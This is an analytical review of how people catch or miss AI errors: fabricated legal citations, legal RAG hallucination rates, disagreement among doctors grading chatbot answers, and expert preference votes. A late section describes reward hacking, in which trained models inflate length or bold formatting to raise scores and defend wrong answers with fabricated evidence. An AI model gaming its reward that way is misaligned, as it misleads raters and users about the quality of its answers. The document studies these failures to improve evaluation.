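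The share of all court cases with known AI hallucinations is a poor measure of how often AI-drafted briefs are wrong. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 known US cases with roughly 40 million filed since 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the first number includes only errors that someone caught. The second includes cases in which nobody used AI.

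In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested directly how often ChatGPT models invent case citations. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

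Small rates per citation can still spoil a large share of briefs. If errors occur independently, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one invented case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate per citation. With 20 citations, that is 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower both figures.

Charlotin largely attributes the fall in 2026 to better models and tools. Newer models have not always been better at this, as the results for GPT-5.1 (late 2025) show, but later ones may well have improved.

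### Which lawyers, and which tools

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the firms involved in the 114 US cases involving lawyers that were in the database in October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, about half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. An AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, including ChatGPT in 18 and Westlaw's AI tools in six.

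These figures describe the typical case and don't show which kind of lawyer or product is riskiest. Pfefferkorn notes that solo and small practices dominate the American profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. ChatGPT may top the list because more lawyers use it. The cases also include two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

### Why nobody looked them up

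In many of Pfefferkorn's cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools may produce inaccurate results. That fits *Mata*, but lawyers also have a reason to plead ignorance. Castel had to find bad faith before he could impose sanctions on his own initiative, and he wrote that sloppy research alone would not have been enough. Admitting to the AI use also helps, and judges described it as the simplest way to reduce the penalty in many of the 23 sanctions cases reviewed in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025).

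Ignorance has also become less plausible. Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. Yet five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. Some may have filed the second brief before anyone challenged the first. But Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for a US campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

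Time pressure is a common explanation. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers told the court they had lacked time to check, and Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads and little support in small offices. Lack of time is a better reason for not reading 30 decisions in full than for not looking them up, which takes a minute or two each. Schwartz had even obtained a one-month extension before he filed.

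A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases can still file one if someone else does the research. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and asked nothing about the research. Knowing the risk would have helped him only if he had also known that a chatbot was involved. It is also now easy to use AI without meaning to. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported that an English crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and said it understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search.

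In all of these accounts, the lawyers could have checked but did not recognize when they needed to. Schwartz's own search for *Varghese* correctly found nothing, but he explained the result away. His reasoning would have been sensible a few years earlier, when invented cases were rare and a missing case usually meant a typing error or a gap in the database. Liu and colleagues found such gaps in CourtListener, a free repository of court opinions, where searches for 132 correct citations returned nothing. An automated checker built on GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of those citations as invented. A lawyer who finds nothing should therefore try another database, and leave the case out if that fails too.

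A fixed rule can spare lawyers from deciding whether to check citations. Florida has amended its court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Developers could tell lawyers who rate AI answers to open every citation before choosing an answer. A signature alone would not be enough, because LoDuca signed his brief under penalty of perjury and it still contained invented citations.

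### Tools that retrieve real documents

Lawyers may also skip the check because they believe the software has done it. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought that her AI platform connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. It did neither, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight filings.

Some products do search a legal database. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software finds documents that seem relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations (false or invented output) "to nearly zero".

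*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of claim by putting more than 200 legal questions to three commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, the most accurate, answered 65% correctly. In one answer it applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, an error that checking that the precedent existed would not have caught.

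The researchers chose questions that would expose weaknesses, so a lawyer's everyday error rate could be lower. The products tested are also out of date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that the tests took place in May 2024. It also describes a July 2025 comparison in which specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80% and human lawyers scored 69%. On that evidence, a lawyer who refused to use these tools could make more mistakes.

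*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found that retrieval still does not remove the problem. It tested eight research systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The 8% figure is doubtful because a narrower count for the same system, limited to claims that contradicted the evidence, should have been no higher than 8% but was 17%. The results cannot show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved, because these systems were not commercial products and the two studies used different definitions.

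### Real cases that do not support the argument

The brief in *Mata* also contained errors that no citation search would reveal. Castel found that only one of the real cases in it fully supported the point the lawyers cited it for, and one other did so in part. Avianca's lawyers had noticed these errors as well as the missing cases.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who looks up the citation will find the 30-day deadline and will see the mistake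 only if they know the exception or think to look for one.

Catching such errors takes legal expertise, because the checker has to work out what a decision settled, whether it binds the court hearing the case, whether a later ruling changed it, and whether it applies to the client's facts.

Even a lawyer who knows where to look may correct only the obvious errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted to using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

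False quotations and misstatements of law may be replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes this form. Charlotin's database probably undercounts these errors, because they point less clearly to AI than an invented case does and courts do not usually punish a statement of law just for being incorrect. Lawyers have always exaggerated what real cases support.

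Real cases that a memo misdescribes are harder to keep out of preference data than invented ones. Anyone can follow an instruction to open each citation, which would expose most invented cases in minutes. A lawyer comparing two AI-written memos would have to read the decisions cited in both to find the misdescribed ones, and a lawyer who skips that reading may well prefer the memo whose cases seem to fit the argument better.

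## Doctors grading AI answers against written criteria

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, but a psychiatrist who doubts an AI's answer to a suicidal user has no such record to check and usually never learns what the user did next. Developers try to make judgements like this more consistent by giving every rater the same rubric. Two studies from 2026 measured how well doctors agree when they grade answers this way, and found the disagreement in quite different places.

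### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate how GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answered 90 invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it.

The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability and boundaries. The boundaries score covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and advises professional help. Before starting, the three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

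The doctors still agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Across all factors the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers.

The researchers also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the amount they would expect by chance:

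α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much raters differ when they score the same answer, and D_e is how much two random scores from the whole dataset differ. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the negative value to psychiatrists systematically scoring an answer low when one of the others scored it high. A simpler pattern can also produce a negative value. Suppose two psychiatrists give every answer a 4 and the third gives every answer a 2. On each answer, two of the three possible pairs of raters differ, so D_o is 2/3. Two random scores from the pool differ only 4/9 of the time, since they often come from the same person. Alpha is then 1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5, even though no psychiatrist scored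 any answer above another.

In the actual scores, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Because C gave nearly every answer the same score, C can't have been reversing another rater's ranking.

Both statistics compare disagreement with the overall spread of scores, so they can also be low when the answers are too similar for scores to vary much. In *MedTutor* (2026), a study of a teaching system for radiologists, three radiologists scored one model's educational material within a point of each other 94% of the time, yet alpha was −0.228. A small spread probably also explains part of the psychiatrists' poor result on the two harm scales, because all three gave average scores of about 4 or higher, where 5 means no harm.

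### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

In interviews afterwards, the three described different clinical outlooks. Expert A put safety first, asking "could this hurt someone?" and passing most answers that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised culture and context. An answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and the AI can't identify who is reading, so C wanted it to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

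Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would settle such differences between experts, because one of them would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Expert B said there is no objective test for a good response.

That is convincing for empathy, but the dispute over boundaries also seems to result from a badly written criterion. On the rubric, a 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer, and A on everything else.

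Two yes-or-no questions might have removed much of this disagreement. Does the answer say that it comes from an AI? Does it recommend professional care where needed? A and C would probably have answered the first almost identically. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer would have known exactly what they disagreed about.

C gave the lowest average scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest on both harm scales, at 4.73 and 4.78, so C was not simply a harsh marker. A 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C considered the answers safer than the others did, and apparently found them harmless but not good enough. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw more potential harm than the others.

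The doctors disagreed widely on some of the most dangerous subjects. On answers about suicidal thoughts, a typical rating lay 0.598 points from the panel's average. The figure was 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten types of risk. The study's abstract says disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but it was marginally higher, at 0.602, on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between subjects are small on a five-point scale. Clearer evidence comes from the individual answers, where the six most disputed all concerned suicide or self-harm.

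Psychiatrists have good reason to be unsure here. Expert A pointed out that reassurance can feel supportive now but delay treatment for years, and that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy.

### 186 physicians and yes-or-no criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, which OpenAI had collected for its HealthBench test. Each physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met a particular criterion. The 34 criteria covered matters such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking for missing context. Of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, 94.1% had exactly two graders.

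The HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria met 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 35% disagreement, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. They were therefore only somewhat more consistent than the three psychiatrists.

Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide the variation in verdicts by source.

| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
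|---|---|
| Which physician was grading | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

The first row shows that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The second row shows that answers met some criteria more often than others. But the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so knowing it is little help in predicting where physicians will disagree.

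The residual includes differences between answers that graders agreed on, because the model has no separate term for whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless treat the residual as noise, made up of physicians' different reactions to particular cases and their own inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

We can use the disagreement rate to estimate roughly how much of the residual is real disagreement. If verdicts are scored as 1 or 0, the variance between two graders of the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4 points for general strictness, disagreement about particular cases accounts for at most 60 of the residual's 81.8 points. The other 20 or more points come from differences between answers that both graders recognised.

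Very little predicted which cases would divide the physicians. Medical specialties did not differ significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and a program that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion did only slightly better than guessing. Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

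### Missing context and real uncertainty

The clearest clue came from labels that another group of physicians had given to some of the prompts: no uncertainty, uncertainty that more information could resolve, or only real medical uncertainty.

| Type of prompt | Cases in which graders disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
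| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Suppose a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. One grader might assume an average child and accept the answer, while another might fault the AI for not asking. Real medical uncertainty need not cause such disagreement, because two doctors who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that an answer should state this.

The effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and missing information may not be the whole cause. Physicians disagreed most over criteria about seeking context, doing so in 30% of cases. Those criteria probably come up more often when context is missing, and they may be harder to judge for other reasons. Still, the psychiatrists described the same problem. Expert B had to imagine who was receiving each answer, and said another rater might imagine someone else.

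### Why the studies point in different directions

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers chose the raters. Jafari and colleagues deliberately selected psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients. One rater with an unusual standard accounts for a third of the scores in a panel of three, but would have little effect on the results among 186 physicians.

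The scale also affects how often doctors disagree. If one doctor habitually gives a 4 out of 5 and another a 2, their scores differ on every answer, whereas with yes-or-no verdicts their difference in strictness shows only when an answer is close to the borderline.

The psychiatrists also judged broad qualities such as empathy, which leave plenty of room for a psychiatrist's own outlook to affect the score. HealthBench's physicians applied narrower criteria that other physicians had already validated, and that validation may have removed the most contentious ones.

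Another reason to think the HealthBench physicians may have had stable differences is that the 2.4% measures only general strictness, averaged over every criterion a physician applied. Rater C, who was harsh on boundaries but lenient on harm, would have looked fairly ordinary on that measure, with an overall average of 3.64 against B's 3.76. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, the share of variation attributed to the criterion itself fell by half. Roughly 8% of the variation may therefore come from physicians' stable views about particular criteria, about three times the share for general strictness.

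### Questions with a right answer

Doctors agree more when they judge facts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used questions from flashcards that German medical students study for their state examination. Each question had a single blank for a word or short term. Ten physicians judged five models' answers to 200 of these questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide.

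Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612, without any discussion beforehand. The psychiatrists agreed far less, even after 90 minutes of discussion. The same ten physicians agreed much less when they rated each question as easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of only 0.208.

The physicians could see the flashcard's answer while they judged correctness. This probably made them agree more, and would have done so even where the card was wrong.

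Other panels show a similar range. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians rated the accuracy of answers with an ICC of 0.852. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, where clinicians rated empathy and comprehensibility as well as correctness, the ICC for a single clinician was 0.109. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), the average scores of one panel of four physicians had an ICC of 0.653 for whether a health summary was relevant, but −0.088 for whether its reasoning was justifiable.

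### What averaging does to disagreement

The usual response to disagreement is to average several ratings, which reduces errors that vary from rater to rater. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

ICC_k = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where k is the number of raters and ICC is the figure for one of them. Three psychiatrists with a single-rater ICC of 0.269 should reach 0.525, which is what Jafari and colleagues found. Six senior diabetes clinicians in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had almost the same results: 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for an average of three. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability, a developer would need nine psychiatrists for the pooled scores and 32 for boundaries.

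A rater who is strict with every answer is a minor problem if everyone rates every answer, because that rater lowers all the averages equally and the ranking stays the same. In a large project, though, different people usually rate different answers, so an answer can score badly because it went to a strict rater. Developers can correct for this by comparing each rating with that rater's own average.

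Averaging works much less well when raters differ in outlook. When A gave an answer's boundaries a 4 and C gave them a 2, the average was 3, which on the rubric means the answer has a partial disclaimer and is mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit that description. Hiring 32 psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but it would depend on how many of them thought like C. If every rater makes the same mistake, averaging does not reduce it.

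A majority vote has similar limits. For another 3,600 questions in the German study, two physicians judged each answer, and a third voted if they had not produced a majority. The third vote settled 91.6% of those cases. But a third vote on a yes-or-no question always breaks a tie unless the voter abstains, so this figure does not show that the verdicts became more accurate.

AI models could supply more votes cheaply. Philipp and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). But it never abstained, even on the hardest questions. Four of the five models that graded their own answers also scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did.

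### Keeping disagreement, or choosing one target

Jafari and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement between raters in the data. Raters would state their clinical framework before they started, and developers would store it with each score. Answers that divided the experts could go to a person for further review. A crisis hotline could give more weight to raters whose outlook suited its callers.

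Some reward models can already represent disagreement. The one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts both an average score and how widely scores will vary. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that learns the full distribution of scores, which is useful because the study found that human scores often form separate clusters rather than scattering around one average.

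But a chatbot has to send one reply, and reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize. Someone must still decide whether that number is the average, a cautious low estimate or the score from one group of experts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse views can lose them if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Matching a general-purpose chatbot's outlook to its user is also difficult, because the next person could be idly curious or in crisis.

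Separate scores are still useful because they can help developers find an answer that satisfies everyone. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A did not require one, but nothing in A's account suggests an objection to it. An answer that included the reminder and recommended professional help might well have earned a 4 from both, but a developer who saw only the average of 3 could not know that.

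Some disagreements are not worth keeping. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) compares two clinicians who reject an AI's recommendation of the same drug: a new nurse practitioner who doesn't know the drug, and an experienced physician who has noticed that the patient's potassium is 5.6. Their decisions look identical in the data, but only the physician's is good evidence about the recommendation. Likewise, two physicians with the same clinical philosophy may reach different verdicts if one trusts an invented reference and the other looks it up. Keeping both verdicts in a dataset as legitimate views would preserve the first physician's mistake.

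Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much the raters understood about AI, which none of the three main studies recorded. Jafari and colleagues list the psychiatrists' degrees, specialties, therapeutic training and years of experience. Borgohain and Mariathas had only anonymous identifiers, so they had to infer even a physician's specialty from the cases each one graded. The physicians in the German study were co-authors of the paper, so some may have known more about language models than most doctors do. The form let them abstain when they lacked medical expertise, but had no equivalent option for when they were unsure how models fail. They abstained more often on hard questions (a median of 13.7%) than on easy ones (2.7%).

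In the interviews, Rater C was surprised that so few answers reminded the user that they came from an AI, which may mean that C had expected chatbots to behave differently. It is impossible to say whether more experience with chatbots would have changed C's scores.

### When editing stops helping

HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve a model's answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers from September 2024 models scored higher after doctors edited them, while doctors who wrote their own answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring physicians, and physicians who worked from these answers did not improve them.

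The test may undervalue the physicians' work. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers against a list of criteria, so an answer could score higher by covering more points. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors answering patients' questions, the doctors changed only 34 of 144 AI drafts and often tried to make long ones shorter. A cut that makes an answer easier for a patient to follow could lower its rubric score.

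Later results suggest the gap is real, at least on OpenAI's own tests. On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of clinical tasks, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Those physicians wrote their own answers, so the result does not show what editing would have added. By contrast, on *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, only the expert response passed the threshold physicians had set for covering the important points.

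If the HealthBench result holds more widely, developers should be wary of training a strong model on physicians' rewrites of its answers. Training a model to imitate people's answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, works only when those answers are better than the model's own.

Physicians may still have errors to correct, because an average score can stay the same if a physician fixes a dangerous dose in one answer and removes a useful detail from several others. Asking physicians to mark a specific error and give a source for the correction would keep the dose fix without losing the useful details. It would also let someone else check whether the physician was right.

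## Professionals choosing the answer they prefer

A doctor who picks the better of two answers, rather than judging one quality at a time from a rubric, has to decide which qualities matter and by how much. Only the choice is recorded. Two large projects have collected such choices from professionals, one in medicine and one across 44 occupations.

### Clinicians asking their own questions

On the MedArena website, clinicians type in a question, read answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or neither. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models between March and November 2025. Most of the clinicians were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers.

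Clinicians who ask their own questions know what they meant, which avoids the missing context that made the HealthBench graders disagree. But people often ask about things they don't know, and a doctor who has forgotten a treatment threshold would have trouble noticing that both answers get it wrong. Other users were clearly testing the models. One explained that a microscope image showed a classic neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and that the losing model had made up a different feature. The ranking counts votes from both kinds of user equally.

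Only 153 of the votes came with a written reason. GPT-4o mini sorted these reasons into categories, and about a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines. The figure for accuracy could be low because both answers were often correct or because clinicians missed errors. At least one clinician did check a reference, which Steven Schwartz's colleague failed to do in *Mata*, and complained that a model "seems to have pulled up a reference which does not exist".

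### How the votes become a ranking

Wu and colleagues ranked the models in two ways. One was the Elo system from chess, which starts every model at 1,000 points and updates the ratings after each vote:

new rating = old rating + 4 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the model's chance of winning, based on the two ratings beforehand. A model therefore gains more by beating a higher-rated model than by beating a lower-rated one.

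Elo ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive, so the researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Reward models use the same formula, but they score every answer separately, while MedArena gives each language model a single score for all its answers. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.95. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

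### How much style mattered

The answers that clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for those they rejected. To separate style from everything else, the researchers added stylistic features to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a single feature it looks like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(s_A − s_B) + w(x_A − x_B)]))

Here s_A and s_B are the ratings of the two models, x_A and x_B are the amounts of the feature in their answers, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. The study used five features and put their differences on a common scale.

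| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

If these weights are ordinary log-odds, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise evenly matched answer would win about 65% of the time. Length no longer had a clear effect, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more bold text.

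The negative weight for lists may not mean that clinicians dislike them. The researchers counted each hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item, which would miss numbered lists. Models also mark bold text with pairs of asterisks, so a simple count could have recorded some bold phrases as list items.

Controlling for style changed the order of the models only a little. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third. Wu and colleagues concluded that superficial style does not drive the ranking.

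That is fair for the order of the models, but a correlation does not show whether the gaps between them have shrunk. If every rating moved halfway towards the average, the correlation would still be 1. In the published ratings, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161 once the researchers allowed for style. On the usual Elo scale, that lowers its expected share of wins against Claude from 81% to 72%. Style may therefore account for a good part of the lead, although each rating is uncertain by roughly 50 points and bold text may partly reflect a better-organised answer.

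### Why a small effect grows in training

A feature of an answer can have almost no effect on a ranking of existing models and still do a lot of damage in training. Suppose raters slightly prefer bold text, so each bold phrase adds 0.05 to an answer's score. "Quality" here is the score an answer would get without any bold text.

| Model | Quality | Bold phrases per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
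| A | 2 | 9 | 2.45 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| C after training | 0 | 60 | 3.00 |

Removing the effect of bold text would leave models A, B and C in the same order with nearly the same gaps, because all three use about the same amount. But if a developer trains C to raise its score, the training can change how much bold it uses. Adding 50 bold phrases is much easier than improving C's knowledge of pharmacology, and it moves C from last place to first without making its medical answers better.

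The correlation of 0.96 mainly describes the 12 models in the study. A developer planning to train a model on these votes should look at the weights, and the weight for bold text is clearly above zero. The example is exaggerated, since a reward model won't necessarily keep adding 0.05 for each phrase, and the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour would limit the change.

This happens in practice with answer length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against a reward model with a standard method increased its average answer on a set of test questions from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models adding repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases to such answers.

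Wu and colleagues used doctors' votes only to rank models, and neither result comes from training on those votes. But even a weak preference can matter in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data.

Developers can correct for a bias they know about. With an adjusted reward, Qwen3-8B's answers stayed at 1,178 tokens while its score on the same test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But reward models have several such biases at once, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that blocking one can push training towards the others. A model that is no longer rewarded for longer answers might use more bold text or agree with the user more often.

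Fresh votes from experts during training would help with some of these problems. Doctors would presumably reject an answer with 60 bold phrases. Convincing false evidence is harder to address. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites research in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence, so that human approval rose while correctness barely changed. Experts who open the references can resist this, but many won't open them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour answers that are "incorrect but persuasive".

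### Professionals comparing AI work with human work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave experts far longer to look at the answers. It collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on their own work. Each task included a request, a human expert's finished work and, often, reference files.

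For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with the human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, beating or tying the human's work 47.6% of the time.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader familiar with chatbots could have guessed which work came from AI, and might then have marked it down or checked it more carefully. AI literacy could therefore have both improved the checking and undermined the blinding.

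### What 71% agreement means

Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted opposite verdicts as no agreement, and a tie against a win or a loss as half agreement. They didn't correct for chance agreement, arguing that statistics such as Cohen's kappa are less suited to ordered verdicts (loss, tie, win), although weighted kappa can handle them.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because it varies so much between models. GPT-4o beat the human only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted at random but favoured the human 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree on 52%. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. The paper's explanation is that weak work is easier to tell from a human's.

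If chance agreement was about 55% overall, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.35. That is almost the same as the HealthBench physicians' 0.36, despite an hour or more of study for each comparison.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The paper describes this as only 5% below the experts' agreement with one another, but on the same assumption about chance, the grader's agreement beyond chance was only about two-thirds of a second expert's. The grader also agreed with the experts less when judging OpenAI's stronger models.

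Other researchers now use AI judges for GDPval tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Why the graders chose as they did

GDPval's graders had to justify their choices in writing. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and did not provide it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting.

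Claude Opus 4.1 came first, although it stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Some of the formatting faults were serious. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring errors. A client can't use a slide with half its text cut off, so graders were right to care about formatting. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a long prompt that mainly told it to convert each page to an image and inspect the layout. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from an instruction to check for correctness, but the layout fixes probably account for much of it.

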